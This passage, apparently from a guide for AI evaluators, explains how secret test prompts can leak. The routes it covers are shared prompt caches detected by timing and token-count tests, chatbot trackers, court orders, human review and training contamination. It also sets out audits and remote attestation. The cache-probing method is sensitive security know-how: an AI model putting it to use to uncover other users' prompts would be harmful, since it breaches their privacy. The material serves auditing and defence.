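An account produced a cache miss by sending a prompt of 5,000 random letters separated by spaces. Each letter is one token, and the chance that two such prompts share their first 15 letters is below 10⁻²⁵, so the cache could not already contain a useful match. To produce a hit, a "victim" account sent a random prompt between 1 and 25 times, and an "attacker" account then sent a prompt with the same first 4,750 letters and a different ending. The researchers limited every reply to one token so that the response time mostly reflected the time spent processing the prompt.

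They collected 250 response times from each procedure, in random order, and compared them with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For any time t, let H(t) be the share of responses in the hit procedure that arrived within t, and let M(t) be the same share for the miss procedure. The test measures the largest lead of the hit procedure:

D = maximum of H(t) − M(t) over all t

Without a cache, both procedures produce only misses, and D should be close to zero. Gu and colleagues counted a cache as detected only if chance would produce a lead that large in fewer than one in 100 million tests (a threshold of 10⁻⁸). With 250 measured times from each procedure, the lead must be about 27 percentage points to meet that threshold. The test therefore gives almost no false alarms, but it will usually miss a cache that produces a hit in only a tenth of requests.

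The researchers first used a single account in both roles. Where they detected a cache, they tested two users in the same organization, then two users with no connection. Each test cost at most $8.44 on the chat models.

They detected caching at 8 of the 17 providers. At seven of these (Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate), unconnected users shared the cache for at least one model. At the eighth, Anthropic, only users within the same organization shared a cache, as its documentation stated.

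At OpenAI, the tests detected cache sharing only within an organization for GPT-4o mini, but across all users for the embedding model. The test missed this wider sharing when the victim sent each prompt once (p = 0.41) or five times (p = 0.20), but detected it with 25 repetitions (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁹). Gu and colleagues suggest that the service spread requests at random over several servers with separate caches, so the victim had to store the prompt in many of them before the attacker was likely to reach one that held it.

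The researchers informed the providers in October 2024. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organizations or updating their documentation, and OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper appeared. The audit is therefore evidence only of what providers did in 2024.

### A cache that the timing test missed

DeepSeek was one of the nine providers at which Gu and colleagues detected no cache, but it had one. In August 2024, DeepSeek had announced a disk cache for all API users, and each response included a count of the tokens that came from it. The researchers used these counts to confirm that their procedure was producing hits. But response times for hits and misses did not differ significantly (p = 0.75), even when they allowed for hits being slower.

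The cause is unknown. DeepSeek had advertised that caching cut the wait for the first token of a reply to a 128,000-token prompt from 13 seconds to half a second. At 5,000 tokens, the time saved may have been too small to distinguish from ordinary delays.

According to the counts DeepSeek published, it kept each user's cache separate, as it had promised. The timing test failed to find the cache, so it couldn't have found sharing either. Without those counts, a reader could easily have concluded that DeepSeek had no cache. The correct total is at least 9 of 17 providers with caches, and the test may have missed others among the remaining eight.

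Rerunning the original procedure now could produce more false negatives, because providers have changed what they store. At DeepSeek, if one prompt consists of a report followed by a question, a second prompt with the same report and a different question may miss the cache. The service then detects the shared opening and stores it, so a third prompt with that opening can hit. By default, OpenAI's recent models save the prompt up to the end of the latest message, so a prompt that ends that message differently won't match. Sending exactly the same prompt avoids both problems. With Anthropic, the tester must also turn caching on, or there will be nothing to detect. A positive control within one account would reveal any of these mistakes.

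### Sharing through a gateway

Evaluators use gateways because one gateway account gives access to many companies' models. But a gateway often forwards requests under its own credentials, and a provider separates caches by the credentials it receives. The provider then treats all of the gateway's customers as one customer.

In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested this with OpenRouter, a large gateway, between 12 November and 8 December 2025. The tests covered one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks, which all promised to keep organizations' caches apart. Fahey reached each model directly, through OpenRouter's default credentials, and through OpenRouter with the user's own provider key. For each route, one test used a single account in both roles and another used two accounts. Each test used 250 pairs of hit and miss attempts with random prompts of 4,096 tokens. Fahey applied the same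 timing threshold as Gu and colleagues and also checked the reported token counts.

| Provider | One account, direct | Two accounts, direct | Two accounts, OpenRouter's credentials | Two accounts, users' own keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Cache detected from counts | Not detected | Sharing in 4.8% of requests, from counts | Not detected |
| Groq | Cache detected from both signals | Not detected | Sharing in 100% of requests with a reported count | Not detected |
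| Fireworks | Cache detected from timing | Not detected | Sharing detected from timing | Not detected |

The providers' own separation seems to have worked, but OpenRouter's pooled credentials bypassed it. The last column supports this explanation, because those requests also went through OpenRouter but did not share its credentials.

Neither the counts nor the timing would have been enough alone. For Groq, every count included in a response showed a hit, but the timing result (p = 0.0017) fell far short of the threshold. For Fireworks, only timing revealed the sharing. For OpenAI, the counts showed hits in 4.8% of requests. This was below Fahey's threshold of more than half, but a hit on a random prompt from another account is very unlikely to be a coincidence. A timing test could not have found this sharing, because so few hits can produce a lead of only about 5 percentage points. A small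 test of the counts would probably have missed it too. If each request had an independent 4.8% chance of a hit, ten requests would show none about 61% of the time.

### The four-request test

*KeyPooling* (Sun et al., August 2026) uses a much shorter test based on reported token counts. It needs two accounts, Alice and Bob, and two long random prompts, P and Q.

1. Alice sends P.
2. Bob sends P.
3. Alice sends P again.
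4. Bob sends Q, which nobody has sent before.

The tester writes down the number of cached tokens in each response. The letter h stands for any number above zero.

| Counts | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| [0, h, h, 0] | Bob's request reused computation from Alice's prompt, so the accounts shared a cache |
| [0, 0, h, 0] | Alice's repeat reached a cache, but Bob's request did not |
| [0, 0, 0, 0] | Inconclusive, because there is no sign that the service cached P at all |
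| Any count above zero for Q | Invalid, because something other than P and Q came from the cache, such as instructions that the gateway adds to every prompt |

Alice's repeat is the positive control, but [0, 0, h, 0] is still inconclusive because Bob's request can itself put P into the cache. If the accounts share a cache but Alice's first prompt has not yet entered it when Bob sends his request, Bob would get a miss, and Alice's repeat would then hit the entry his request created. DeepSeek's cache takes seconds to build, and Anthropic's becomes available only once the first response has started. The tester should wait for Alice's first reply, pause for several seconds before sending Bob's request, and repeat the whole test with new random prompts.

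Sun and colleagues ran the test on five open-source gateways that developers can install themselves. None gave each customer a separate provider credential by default. When two customers shared one credential, the test returned [0, 1408, 1408, 0] on all five gateways with OpenAI. It returned the same pattern with Anthropic, where the nonzero counts were between 1,066 and 1,074.

A gateway with thousands of customers will have to put many of them in the same cache, unless the provider offers another way to separate them. OpenAI separates caches by organization, and a customer has to ask OpenAI to create an additional organization. Anthropic allows 100 workspaces per organization.

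The researchers repeated Fahey's comparison on one OpenRouter route. Bob read from Alice's cache in all five trials that used OpenRouter's credentials and in none of the five that used separate keys. The five trials without sharing are weak evidence by themselves, since the 95% interval extends to a sharing rate of 52%, but their contrast with the other five is much more informative.

They also examined the 28 closed chat models that appeared in OpenRouter's daily rankings of the 50 most used models between 26 July and 1 August 2026. For 12 of them, they found a route on which one account read another's cache. These 12 accounted for 33.7% of the 28 models' token volume and 7.1% of OpenRouter's total. The other 16 cannot be counted as isolated, because only one gave a clean negative result, while eleven were inconclusive and four remained untested. The results also do not show that a third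 of the 28 models' traffic was exposed, because the study used one pair of accounts and OpenRouter can send requests for the same model along different routes.

### Keeping a test out of shared caches

The simplest precaution is to connect directly to the provider. If a project needs a gateway, the tester should supply their own provider key and turn off any option that lets the gateway fall back on its own credentials after an error. Even then, the tester needs to check the provider's cache rules. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (2026) found one commercial service whose documentation describes a single cache for all customers.

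Teams inside one company may also need separate caches, for example when one team writes a secret test and another builds the product being tested. These teams need separate organizations if they use OpenAI, or Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud. On Anthropic's own API, separate workspaces are enough. Some providers also accept a label that separates caches within an account. DeepSeek's *Rate Limit & Isolation* describes a user ID for this purpose, and OpenAI recommends a separate cache key for each user to help prevent users from probing for one another's prompts.

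A fresh random string at the start of each prompt protects against accidental reuse on any of these services. *Prompt Cache Routing + the `user` Parameter*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, suggests adding a short code such as "e3f9" to benchmark calls that should be unconnected. Four characters are enough to avoid most accidental matches, but an outsider could try all 65,536 combinations. A string of 96 to 128 random bits is practically impossible to guess and takes about 17 to 24 tokens. It has to come before the instructions, because a string at the end leaves the opening unchanged, so the provider could still reuse it. OpenAI and Anthropic both process tool definitions before the messages, so the provider can still reuse those definitions.

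One drawback of the string is that it becomes part of the model's input and may affect the answer. In one set of local tasks, Sun and colleagues found that adding a marker of this kind cut the score from 100 out of 100 to 79 or 85, depending on the marker's form. A pilot of 48 requests to a commercial model showed no loss. An evaluator should therefore first compare scores with and without the string on a small sample, and use the same form of string for every model in a comparison.

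Using a new string each time also costs more. At OpenAI's usual rates for recent models, the input for ten requests with the same fully cached prompt costs 2.15 times as much as the input for one uncached request. With a new string each time, every request is charged at the higher rate for writing to the cache, and the total rises to 12.5 times. Turning caching off lowers it to 10 times. For GPT-5.6 and later, the tester can do this by choosing explicit caching and marking nothing to cache. With Anthropic, leaving out the caching instruction is normally enough.

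The tester should record the cached-token count for every request, along with the model, route, account and time. A count above zero after a fresh random string deserves investigation. It may come from tool definitions or instructions added by a gateway, or the string may not have come first. A count of zero is weaker evidence, because the count may differ from what the servers did. OpenAI defines it as the number of tokens billed at the cached rate and warns that such billing doesn't guarantee that the servers reused stored computation.

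### From the API to a private chat

These results come from APIs and may not apply to incognito or temporary chats. The documented rules on organizations, workspaces and cache keys are for API customers. In a chat app, the provider chooses the caching settings, and the user normally sees no token counts.

A tester could still time an app's replies, but finding no sign of a shared cache would be hard to interpret. If the app puts the account name before the user's message and two accounts have different names, the second account can't reuse the first one's cached message, even if the provider shares its caches among all users. A cache hit could also be harmless, because it may come only from standard instructions that the app uses for everyone. The tester would have to show that the method can detect a repeated prompt within one account's private chats, and then give both accounts the same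 name and settings. Even then, a timing test requires many long random prompts, which could exceed the app's usage limits.

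## Checking what leaves the session

Chatbot websites often load code from other companies for advertising, customer support or error reports, and this code can make the tester's browser send data directly to those companies. The tester can record and search that traffic. To learn how the provider itself handles the chat on its servers, the tester has to rely on published terms, press reports and court records.

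### What browsers send to other companies

For *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) recorded the browser traffic of 20 popular chatbots. They opened a new account on each and typed one prompt, "pregnancy test near me", which involves both health and location. They repeated the prompt in a private chat on the chatbots that offered one. The paper lists seven chatbots with a private mode, but the project website puts the number at ten.

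The researchers searched the traffic for content (the prompt, its keywords, and the chat's title, web address and identifier) and for identity (the user's name, email address, account identifiers and cookies). Websites often compress or encode data before sending it, so the researchers unpacked the traffic first. They also searched for each item in many encoded forms, including hashes. A hash is a code computed from a text. The hash of an email address doesn't show the address, but the same address always produces the same hash, so two companies that receive it can tell they are dealing with the same person.

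In normal chats, 17 of the 20 chatbots shared information with at least one outside company. The exceptions were Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai. Gemini did send data to Google Analytics, but Google owns both.

| What left the browser in normal chats | Examples |
|---|---|
| Text of the prompt and reply | Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn to Microsoft Clarity, which records what users see on a page |
| Keyword from the prompt, in the page title | Claude and Manus to Intercom, a customer support service |
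| Web address or identifier of the chat | 15 chatbots, to 29 destinations |
| Name and email address | Claude and Mistral to Intercom, as soon as the chat page loaded |
| Hashed email address | Perplexity to Singular, a marketing analytics company; SeaArt to TikTok |

Page titles can hint at secret test questions. Some chatbots name a chat after its first prompt, and any outside code that collects the title then receives that hint.

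Private chats sent much less. Only ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Perplexity and Qwen contacted outside companies, and they contacted only Datadog (which monitors software for faults), Mapbox (which supplies maps) and Google. Jazlan and colleagues found no chat content or user identity in what these companies received.

The study's headline comparison exaggerates this benefit of private modes. The researchers counted 178 pairs of a chatbot and an outside web domain in normal chats and 13 in private ones, but the normal-chat count covers all 20 chatbots, while the private count covers only those with a private mode. SeaArt and Genspark, which contacted many advertisers, have no private mode, so they add only to the normal-chat count.

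The researchers also started recording normal chats when the page opened, but private chats only when they switched to private mode. Claude's page sends the user's name and email address to Intercom, an outside company, when it loads. Intercom could therefore have learned who was using Claude just before the private chat began, although it would not have learned what the user then typed.

The study also ran just one session with one prompt in each private mode. Web page code is more predictable than a language model, but a site may load a tracker only for some users, in some countries or after the user accepts cookies. The study used Chrome and did not cover mobile apps.

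A browser recording cannot show where data goes after it reaches the provider's servers. Microsoft's Copilot sends its Clarity data to an address on Copilot's own site, and ChatGPT sends data to its own site with fields that belong to the Datadog and Statsig analytics services. A provider can pass this data on, or send other companies anything else it has received, without involving the browser again.

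### Recording one's own session

A tester can make the same kind of recording with the developer tools built into most browsers. The recording should start before the chatbot's page opens, to capture whatever the page sends while loading. A new browser profile without extensions is best, because an extension can read the page and send its text elsewhere. The tester should also note whether they accepted cookies.

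The tester then opens a private chat, sends a prompt that contains a marker, waits for the full reply and saves the recording as a file. The tester should search this file for the marker, the account's name and email address, and the chat's identifier, each in plain text and in common encoded and hashed forms.

The positive control requires no extra test. The marker has to reach the provider, so the search should find it in the browser's request to the provider's own site. If it doesn't, the recording is incomplete or the site encodes messages in a way the search can't detect, and finding no marker in the traffic to other companies is only weak evidence that it wasn't sent to them. A second recording, of a normal chat, shows which outside companies the site usually contacts.

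The saved file usually contains the cookies that keep the tester logged in. Anyone who publishes the file should remove the cookies first, since another person might be able to use them to access the account.

### The Perplexity lawsuit

Such a recording can reveal the kind of leak alleged in a lawsuit filed on 31 March 2026. David Noel, a user of the AI search service Perplexity, accused the company of sending users' conversations to Meta and Google through advertising trackers. *As Companies Monetize AI, Courts Will Weigh In* (Batt, 2026) reports that the complaint alleged this also happened in Perplexity's incognito mode, which it called a "sham". Slashdot's *Perplexity's 'Incognito Mode' Is a 'Sham,' Lawsuit Says* reports that the evidence came from browser developer tools.

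Noel dropped the case on 1 May, before any defendant had answered the complaint. PPC Land's *Perplexity data lawsuit dropped but the privacy questions remain* (2026) explains that the dismissal was without prejudice, so he can sue again on the same grounds. No court assessed the evidence, and neither the filing nor the dismissal shows whether the allegation was true.

Jazlan and colleagues saw no conversation text go from Perplexity to an outside company, even in a normal chat. This is evidence against the allegation, but only for the time when they tested the site. They give no dates for their recordings, and a website can remove a tracker in a day, so the complaint could still have been accurate when Noel filed it. A dated recording from a private chat in March would be much better evidence than either the study or the complaint.

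According to Batt's account of the complaint, Perplexity told users that incognito threads would not be saved to their history and would expire after 24 hours. Both statements could be true even if a tracker copied every word. Jazlan and colleagues found the same gap more widely in the notices users see when they open a private chat. These mainly cover storage, training and personalization, and don't present the mode as a control on tracking. An evaluator therefore can't cite such a notice as a promise that no outside company receives the chat.

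Lawsuits can uncover evidence that a browser recording can't, because courts can order companies to hand over internal records. In September 2025, a jury ordered Google to pay $425.7 million for allegedly collecting data from millions of users who had switched off a tracking feature. Google has appealed, according to CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*. The same report covers a new suit over a privacy switch in Perplexity's web browser, but the suit's claims are still only allegations.

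### A court order that suspended deletion

A provider's stored copies of a chat leave no trace in the browser, so a tester can't see when the provider stops deleting them. In 2025, a court order stopped OpenAI from deleting ChatGPT's temporary chats. *The New York Times* and other publishers had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to search ChatGPT's answers for copies of their articles. On 13 May, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's objection on 26 June.

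The order covered temporary chats, because OpenAI would otherwise have deleted them within 30 days. It also applied to ordinary chats that users had deleted and to most API traffic. It exempted ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu accounts and API customers with zero-retention contracts.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, and Wang approved the end of the order on 9 October. OpenAI then went back to deleting temporary chats within 30 days, but it still had to keep the data it had already set aside, which dated from April to September. The order came after April, but temporary chats from the end of that month were still within their 30 days when it arrived.

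An evaluator might have run secret questions in a temporary chat in June 2025 and reported that OpenAI would delete them within 30 days. That report would therefore have been wrong, even if the help page supported it. The chat looked the same as it had in April. OpenAI published its explanation in early June, about three weeks after the order, so even a careful reader could not have learned of the order from the company before then.

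OpenAI said that it stored the preserved data separately and that only a small legal and security team could access it. If so, the order didn't expose test questions to training. It mainly affected testers who had promised someone, such as a hospital or a client, that no copy would exist after a certain date.

Courts can also make a provider share chats. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The conversations dated from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order. Removing names gives users some privacy, but a secret test question usually contains no names, so it would pass through unchanged.

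### People who read chats

Contractors also read some users' chats to help improve the model. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, from leaked documents and real prompts, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors for this work. According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, a reviewer reads a conversation, summarises what the user wanted and rates several possible replies from one to seven. The reviewer also sees a summary of the user's memories, which can include personal background and sometimes location.

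The reviewers don't see usernames, and OpenAI first runs the chats through a filter that removes details such as names, addresses and phone numbers. OpenAI acknowledged that the filter can miss unusual identifying details, especially in short conversations. Even a perfect filter does little to protect a benchmark, because it leaves the test question in the chat. A reviewer who sees the memory summary alongside the question might also learn that the user writes AI tests.

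The setting that makes chats eligible for human review is on by default for ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans and off for its business and education plans. Turning it off doesn't exclude earlier chats. Deleting a chat may not exclude it either, because OpenAI may already have copied it into a separate dataset, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. Anthropic told Cox's outlet, 404 Media, that it also uses human review, but only for users who have chosen to help improve its models.

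OpenAI promises not to train on temporary chats that the tester doesn't save, so those chats should not reach these reviewers. The promise does not cover a secret question typed into an ordinary chat by mistake.

On 16 September 2026, two days after Cox's report, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI. *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* (Konnath, 2026) reports their allegations that the company misled them about the privacy of their chats and that "strangers" at other companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. OpenAI confirmed in its replies to 404 Media that people review some chats, but the claims that it misled users and lacked their consent remain allegations. After the story appeared, OpenAI pointed to a page on its website that mentions human review to improve the model's performance.

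The user would not see any of this reading. Cox could describe it because of leaked documents and a reviewer who was willing to talk, and an evaluator can't count on either.

### How test questions escape

Evaluators have often sent test questions to providers under terms that allowed the provider to train on them. In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024), Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues reviewed 255 papers that had used OpenAI's models. They estimated that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million test items from 263 benchmarks to OpenAI in the first year after the models' release. Many researchers had pasted the items into ChatGPT's website while OpenAI could use those chats for training. The review can't show which of these items OpenAI trained on.

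The team behind ARC-AGI, a test built from visual puzzles, treats this exposure as permanent. They call one unpublished set "semi-private" because testing commercial models means sending the puzzles to their providers. They keep a separate private set for a contest whose programs run without internet access, so no provider receives it.

Evaluators can limit the damage by keeping the answers on their own computers. A model may gain little from training on a question alone, but it can memorise the answer if it trains on both. Teams often reveal the answers unknowingly when they ask a second hosted model to grade the replies, because the grading prompt contains the question and the correct answer. They can avoid this by using exact matching, human graders or a grading model on their own machine.

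### Comparing used and withheld questions

An evaluator can't see whether a provider trained on the questions, but can test a later model for signs of it. The evaluator randomly splits the questions into two halves before the first test and sends only one half to the provider. When the provider releases a new model, the evaluator gives it both halves at the same time and under the same settings. If the model does clearly better on the half the provider had already received, those questions probably leaked into its training.

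Random assignment makes this comparison fair. A newer model may do better on both halves because it is more capable, but that gives no reason to expect a larger gain on the used half. Chance can still make one half easier, so the evaluator has to work out how large a gap chance would produce.

Suppose the new model answers 78% of 200 used questions correctly and 70% of 200 withheld ones. Overall it is right 74% of the time, and the usual test for two proportions gives

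z = (0.78 − 0.70) / √(0.74 × 0.26 × (1/200 + 1/200)) = 0.08 / 0.044 ≈ 1.8

The value z is the gap measured in standard errors. It has to exceed 1.96 to meet the common 5% standard, so this result is inconclusive. The 95% interval for the true gap runs from slightly below zero to about 17 percentage points. The result would pass a lower threshold of 1.64, but that threshold is valid only if the evaluator decided before seeing the scores to look only for an advantage on the used half.

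An eight-point gap would be a serious leak. If the model would otherwise have missed 60 of the 200 used questions, a gap of that size means it has picked up the answers to 16 of those 60. A test with 200 questions in each half would detect a true eight-point gap less than half the time, and about 470 per half would raise the chance to 80%. The table assumes a score of 70% on the withheld half and the 1.96 threshold.

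| True advantage on used questions | Chance of detecting it with 200 per half | Questions per half for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 20% | About 1,250 |
| 8 points | 45% | About 470 |
| 15 points | 95% | About 120 |

Many expert-written benchmarks have only a few hundred questions, so they can detect only large leaks. The evaluator can reduce the noise without writing more questions by first running an open model on their own computer, where no provider sees the text. They can then pair questions on which that model performs about equally well and randomly withhold one from each pair, which makes the two halves closer in difficulty. The analysis should compare scores within each pair.

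Similar questions should go in the same half. If a used question asks for the boiling point of a compound and a withheld one asks for the same fact in different words, training on the first will improve the answer to the second. Scores on both halves would rise, and the gap between them would understate the leak.

The two halves must also differ only in whether the provider received them. If a colleague uploads all the questions to a public website, a later model may learn both halves and show no gap. If the team posts only the used half, a gap will appear even if the provider deleted every private chat. Sending the used half to several providers causes a similar problem, because the evaluator can't tell which one leaked it. Using a separate set for each provider avoids this but requires more questions.

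The withheld half works for only one comparison, because the new model's provider then has it too. A team that expects to test several generations of models should divide its questions into more than two parts and release one at a time. A weaker version of this method withholds only the solutions, as Epoch AI did for about 50 problems in FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark. OpenAI, which had funded the work, received those problems without solutions and most of the others with solutions. A set of that size can reveal heavy memorisation of the other solutions but would usually be too small to detect an eight-point advantage.

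A result with no gap shows, within the test's margin of error, that the used questions are still a fair measure of this model, which is often what the evaluator most needs to know. It doesn't show whether the provider stored the questions or had people review them, and the provider might still train on them later.

### The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme finding

A leak is much harder to detect when the secret is a discovery that other people could make for themselves. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in viral DNA. The system resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind widely used gene-editing tools. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits the finding to Claude, "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

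The scientists asked Claude to search a very large DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 AI agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most compelling. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme. The system's function was still unknown in early October, according to *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a CNN story that Scripps News ran.

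Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished research described the same viral sequences. "It is essentially the same finding," he told CNN. He had used Claude extensively for his doctorate, and the *New York Times* account, reprinted by The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude.

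Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had played a larger part in guiding the search than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic responded that it did not train Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team cannot access them.

The match is weak evidence of a leak because, unlike a planted marker, a pattern in viral DNA can be found by anyone who searches the right sequences. A large automated search for unusual reverse transcriptases might well find what a doctoral student working on the same enzymes had found. If Anthropic's account had contained an arbitrary name or a mistake from Mestre's private notes, coincidence would be a much less plausible explanation.

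Anthropic's assurance is equally hard to check. An outsider who had only the announcement and Mestre's chats could not tell whether the agents worked alone, whether a training run had included the chats or whether a scientist had steered the search. Testing Claude wouldn't settle the matter either, because a current model that recognises the pattern may have learned it from coverage of the dispute.

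Account settings also affect what would count as a breach. Anthropic's consumer terms allow it to train on chats from users who agree to this. Training on a researcher's chats would be within the terms if that setting was on, but would break a promise if it was off or the chats were incognito. Any researcher who discusses unpublished work with a chatbot should therefore keep a dated record of the setting.

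Anthropic could produce evidence that outsiders lack. With Mestre's permission, it could search its training data for passages from his chats. It could also show an independent expert the instructions its scientists gave the agents and the records of who opened which transcripts. A similar step preceded the end of a lawsuit against LinkedIn in January 2025, which a user dropped nine days after accusing the company of disclosing customers' private messages to train AI models. CNA's *LinkedIn lawsuit over use of customer data for AI models is dismissed* reports that, according to the user's lawyer, LinkedIn had shown them evidence that it had not used the messages for this. That satisfied the people who saw the evidence, but everyone else had to rely on the lawyer's statement.

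## Evidence from the provider's side, and running the model yourself

An evaluator can get evidence from a provider without going to court. The weakest evidence depends entirely on the provider's word, while stronger evidence shifts some of the trust to an auditor or a chip manufacturer. Evaluators who run a model on their own computer don't have to trust a provider with the prompts, but this is possible only if they can download the model's weights.

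### Contracts

Some providers offer business customers a zero-retention contract, agreeing not to store prompts or replies after answering. This is better evidence than a help page, because the provider can't change the terms by editing a website and the customer can sue over a breach. In 2025, the court order that stopped OpenAI from deleting chats exempted API customers who had such contracts.

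A contract records what the provider owes the customer, which may differ from what its servers do. The evaluator may also be unable to get one for the model they want to test, since Anthropic has decided to require 30-day retention for its most capable models. Before relying on a contract, an evaluator should ask in writing whether it covers the exact model and every feature in the test, because some features, such as file uploads and saved conversations, need storage. They should also ask what happens to prompts that a safety classifier flags, how long the provider keeps cached computation, and which subcontractors handle the data.

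*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) has contributors from Google and from evaluators such as the non-profit AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute. It reports that outside evaluators of closed models usually rely on contracts and promises not to log prompts, which have long kept their test questions confidential. But the prompts still reach the laboratory as readable text, so a mistake there could carry them into a training run.

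Some evaluators also receive a model's weights, for example to measure its internal activity. Trask and colleagues write that this access mostly goes to people with close ties to the laboratory, such as its employees. They know of no outside evaluator who has received unencrypted frontier weights so that a benchmark could stay secret.

### Exports and access requests

Many chatbots let users download their data. People in the European Union and the United Kingdom can also demand a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and the company normally has a month to respond. Such a copy can disprove a deletion claim if it contains a marker from a private chat that the provider should have deleted weeks earlier.

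If the marker is missing, the evaluator learns much less. An export tool collects data only from the systems that engineers have connected to it, and these may not include backups, error logs or safety scores. Jarin and colleagues found a similar gap in chatbots' memory pages, which showed fewer facts than appeared in the models' answers when asked. Copies without names are even harder to find. If a company has removed a user's name from a chat and moved it to a dataset for reviewers, it may no longer know whose chat it was, and European law doesn't require it to re-identify people just to answer a request.

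The evaluator can check whether an export includes private chats. They plant one marker in an ordinary chat and another in a private chat, then request the export a few days later, while the provider still holds both according to its own terms. If only the ordinary marker appears, the export leaves out data that the provider admits to keeping. The private marker's absence from a second export after the deletion date would then be no evidence of deletion.

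### Audits

Auditors can examine source code, server settings and staff access, none of which appears in an export. Their findings apply only to the parts of the system they examined, as they were at the time.

*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit that Meta commissioned from the security firm Trail of Bits. Six consultants reviewed the Private Processing system from 3 to 28 February 2025, with full access to the source code and to working machines. They found no sign that Meta could read users' data during processing or kept it afterwards. The application they reviewed summarised WhatsApp messages. Meta's Incognito Chat, which now runs on the same system, launched 15 months later. The consultants didn't examine physical attacks, the chip makers' firmware or the software from two outside companies that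 the system depends on.

Google hired another security firm, NCC Group, to review its Private AI Compute system. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) report in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* that the review took 100 person-days between April and September 2025, including the time spent on the public summary. The review did not cover the phone apps that use the system or the AMD-based platform that its protected servers run on. An evaluator who cites "an independent audit" of either system should therefore check that it covered the feature and version they tested.

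### How remote attestation works

After an audit, users still don't know whether the server that receives their prompts runs the software that the auditors saw. Remote attestation addresses this problem. It uses a trusted execution environment, which is hardware-protected memory meant to keep even the machine's operator from reading what runs inside. Designs differ in detail, but the main steps are these:

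1. **Protecting the memory.** When the protected machine starts, its processor creates a new encryption key and uses it to encrypt everything the machine holds in memory. An operator who copies the memory gets unreadable data. The processor destroys the key when the machine stops.
2. **Measuring the software.** The processor computes a hash of the first layer of software. Each layer then hashes the next before starting it, up to the program that handles the chat. Any change to the code produces a different hash.
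3. **Signing a report.** Every chip contains a unique secret from the factory, from which it derives a signing key, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that vouch for the key. The signed report contains the hashes, a random number that the user's device has just sent and a public key that the protected machine has just created. The random number stops an attacker from reusing an old report.
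4. **Checking the log.** The user's device verifies the signature and confirms that a public log of approved software lists the same hashes. The provider can add entries to this log but can't remove them, so it can't give one user a special version without leaving a record.
5. **Encrypting the prompt.** The device encrypts the prompt so that only the machine with the matching private key can read it. The provider's other computers pass on data that they can't decrypt.

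A hash alone shows only that the software hasn't changed. To find out what the software is, someone has to build it from published source code and get the same hash. Trask and colleagues point out that one honest outsider who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

Attestation can also reveal leaks that marker tests miss, because a reviewer with the approved code can search it for conditions under which information carries over. If the code can't reach a database of earlier chats, it can't insert them into a prompt, whatever the user types.

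### The Meta, Google and Apple systems

Meta announced Incognito Chat for WhatsApp and the Meta AI app in May 2026. The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp* reports that it runs on Private Processing, the protected system Meta had already developed for WhatsApp. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes the technology. The phone first obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp app without identifying the user. A relay run by another company, currently Fastly, then removes the phone's internet address, so Meta chooses a server without knowing who is asking. The phone checks that server's attestation against a log kept by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company.

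Several features of this design support inward isolation. The program that receives requests has no access to a database and treats each request independently, so the phone has to resend the earlier messages to continue a conversation. Meta has also turned off the persistent prompt cache, so stored computation lasts only as long as the request that produced it.

Researchers can get the programs that run on the protected machines, sometimes after a delay of about 90 days for security fixes. Meta keeps the models and system prompts private but records their hashes in the log. In principle, an evaluator could use these hashes to confirm that two sessions ran the same model with the same instructions, which is impossible with an ordinary chatbot.

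WhatsApp can also produce a report on the phone that lists what the user sent to Private Processing, what came back and which software handled it. The report is off by default, so the evaluator has to turn it on before the test. According to the white paper, the report covers requests for summaries and writing suggestions, so the evaluator should check that it includes Incognito Chat too. The listed data include the phone's language, time zone and phone number country code, any of which could influence an answer if it reached the model.

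In November 2025, Google introduced a system that runs AI features in the cloud on personal data that phones used to process themselves. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) explains that AMD-based protected machines receive the requests, while the models run on Google's own AI chips (TPUs). Google publishes hashes of the programs. But an internal Google service checks the servers' attestation reports, and the user's phone trusts an encryption key that Google releases after this check. At launch, outside experts could not yet inspect the attestation evidence, though Google planned to let them.

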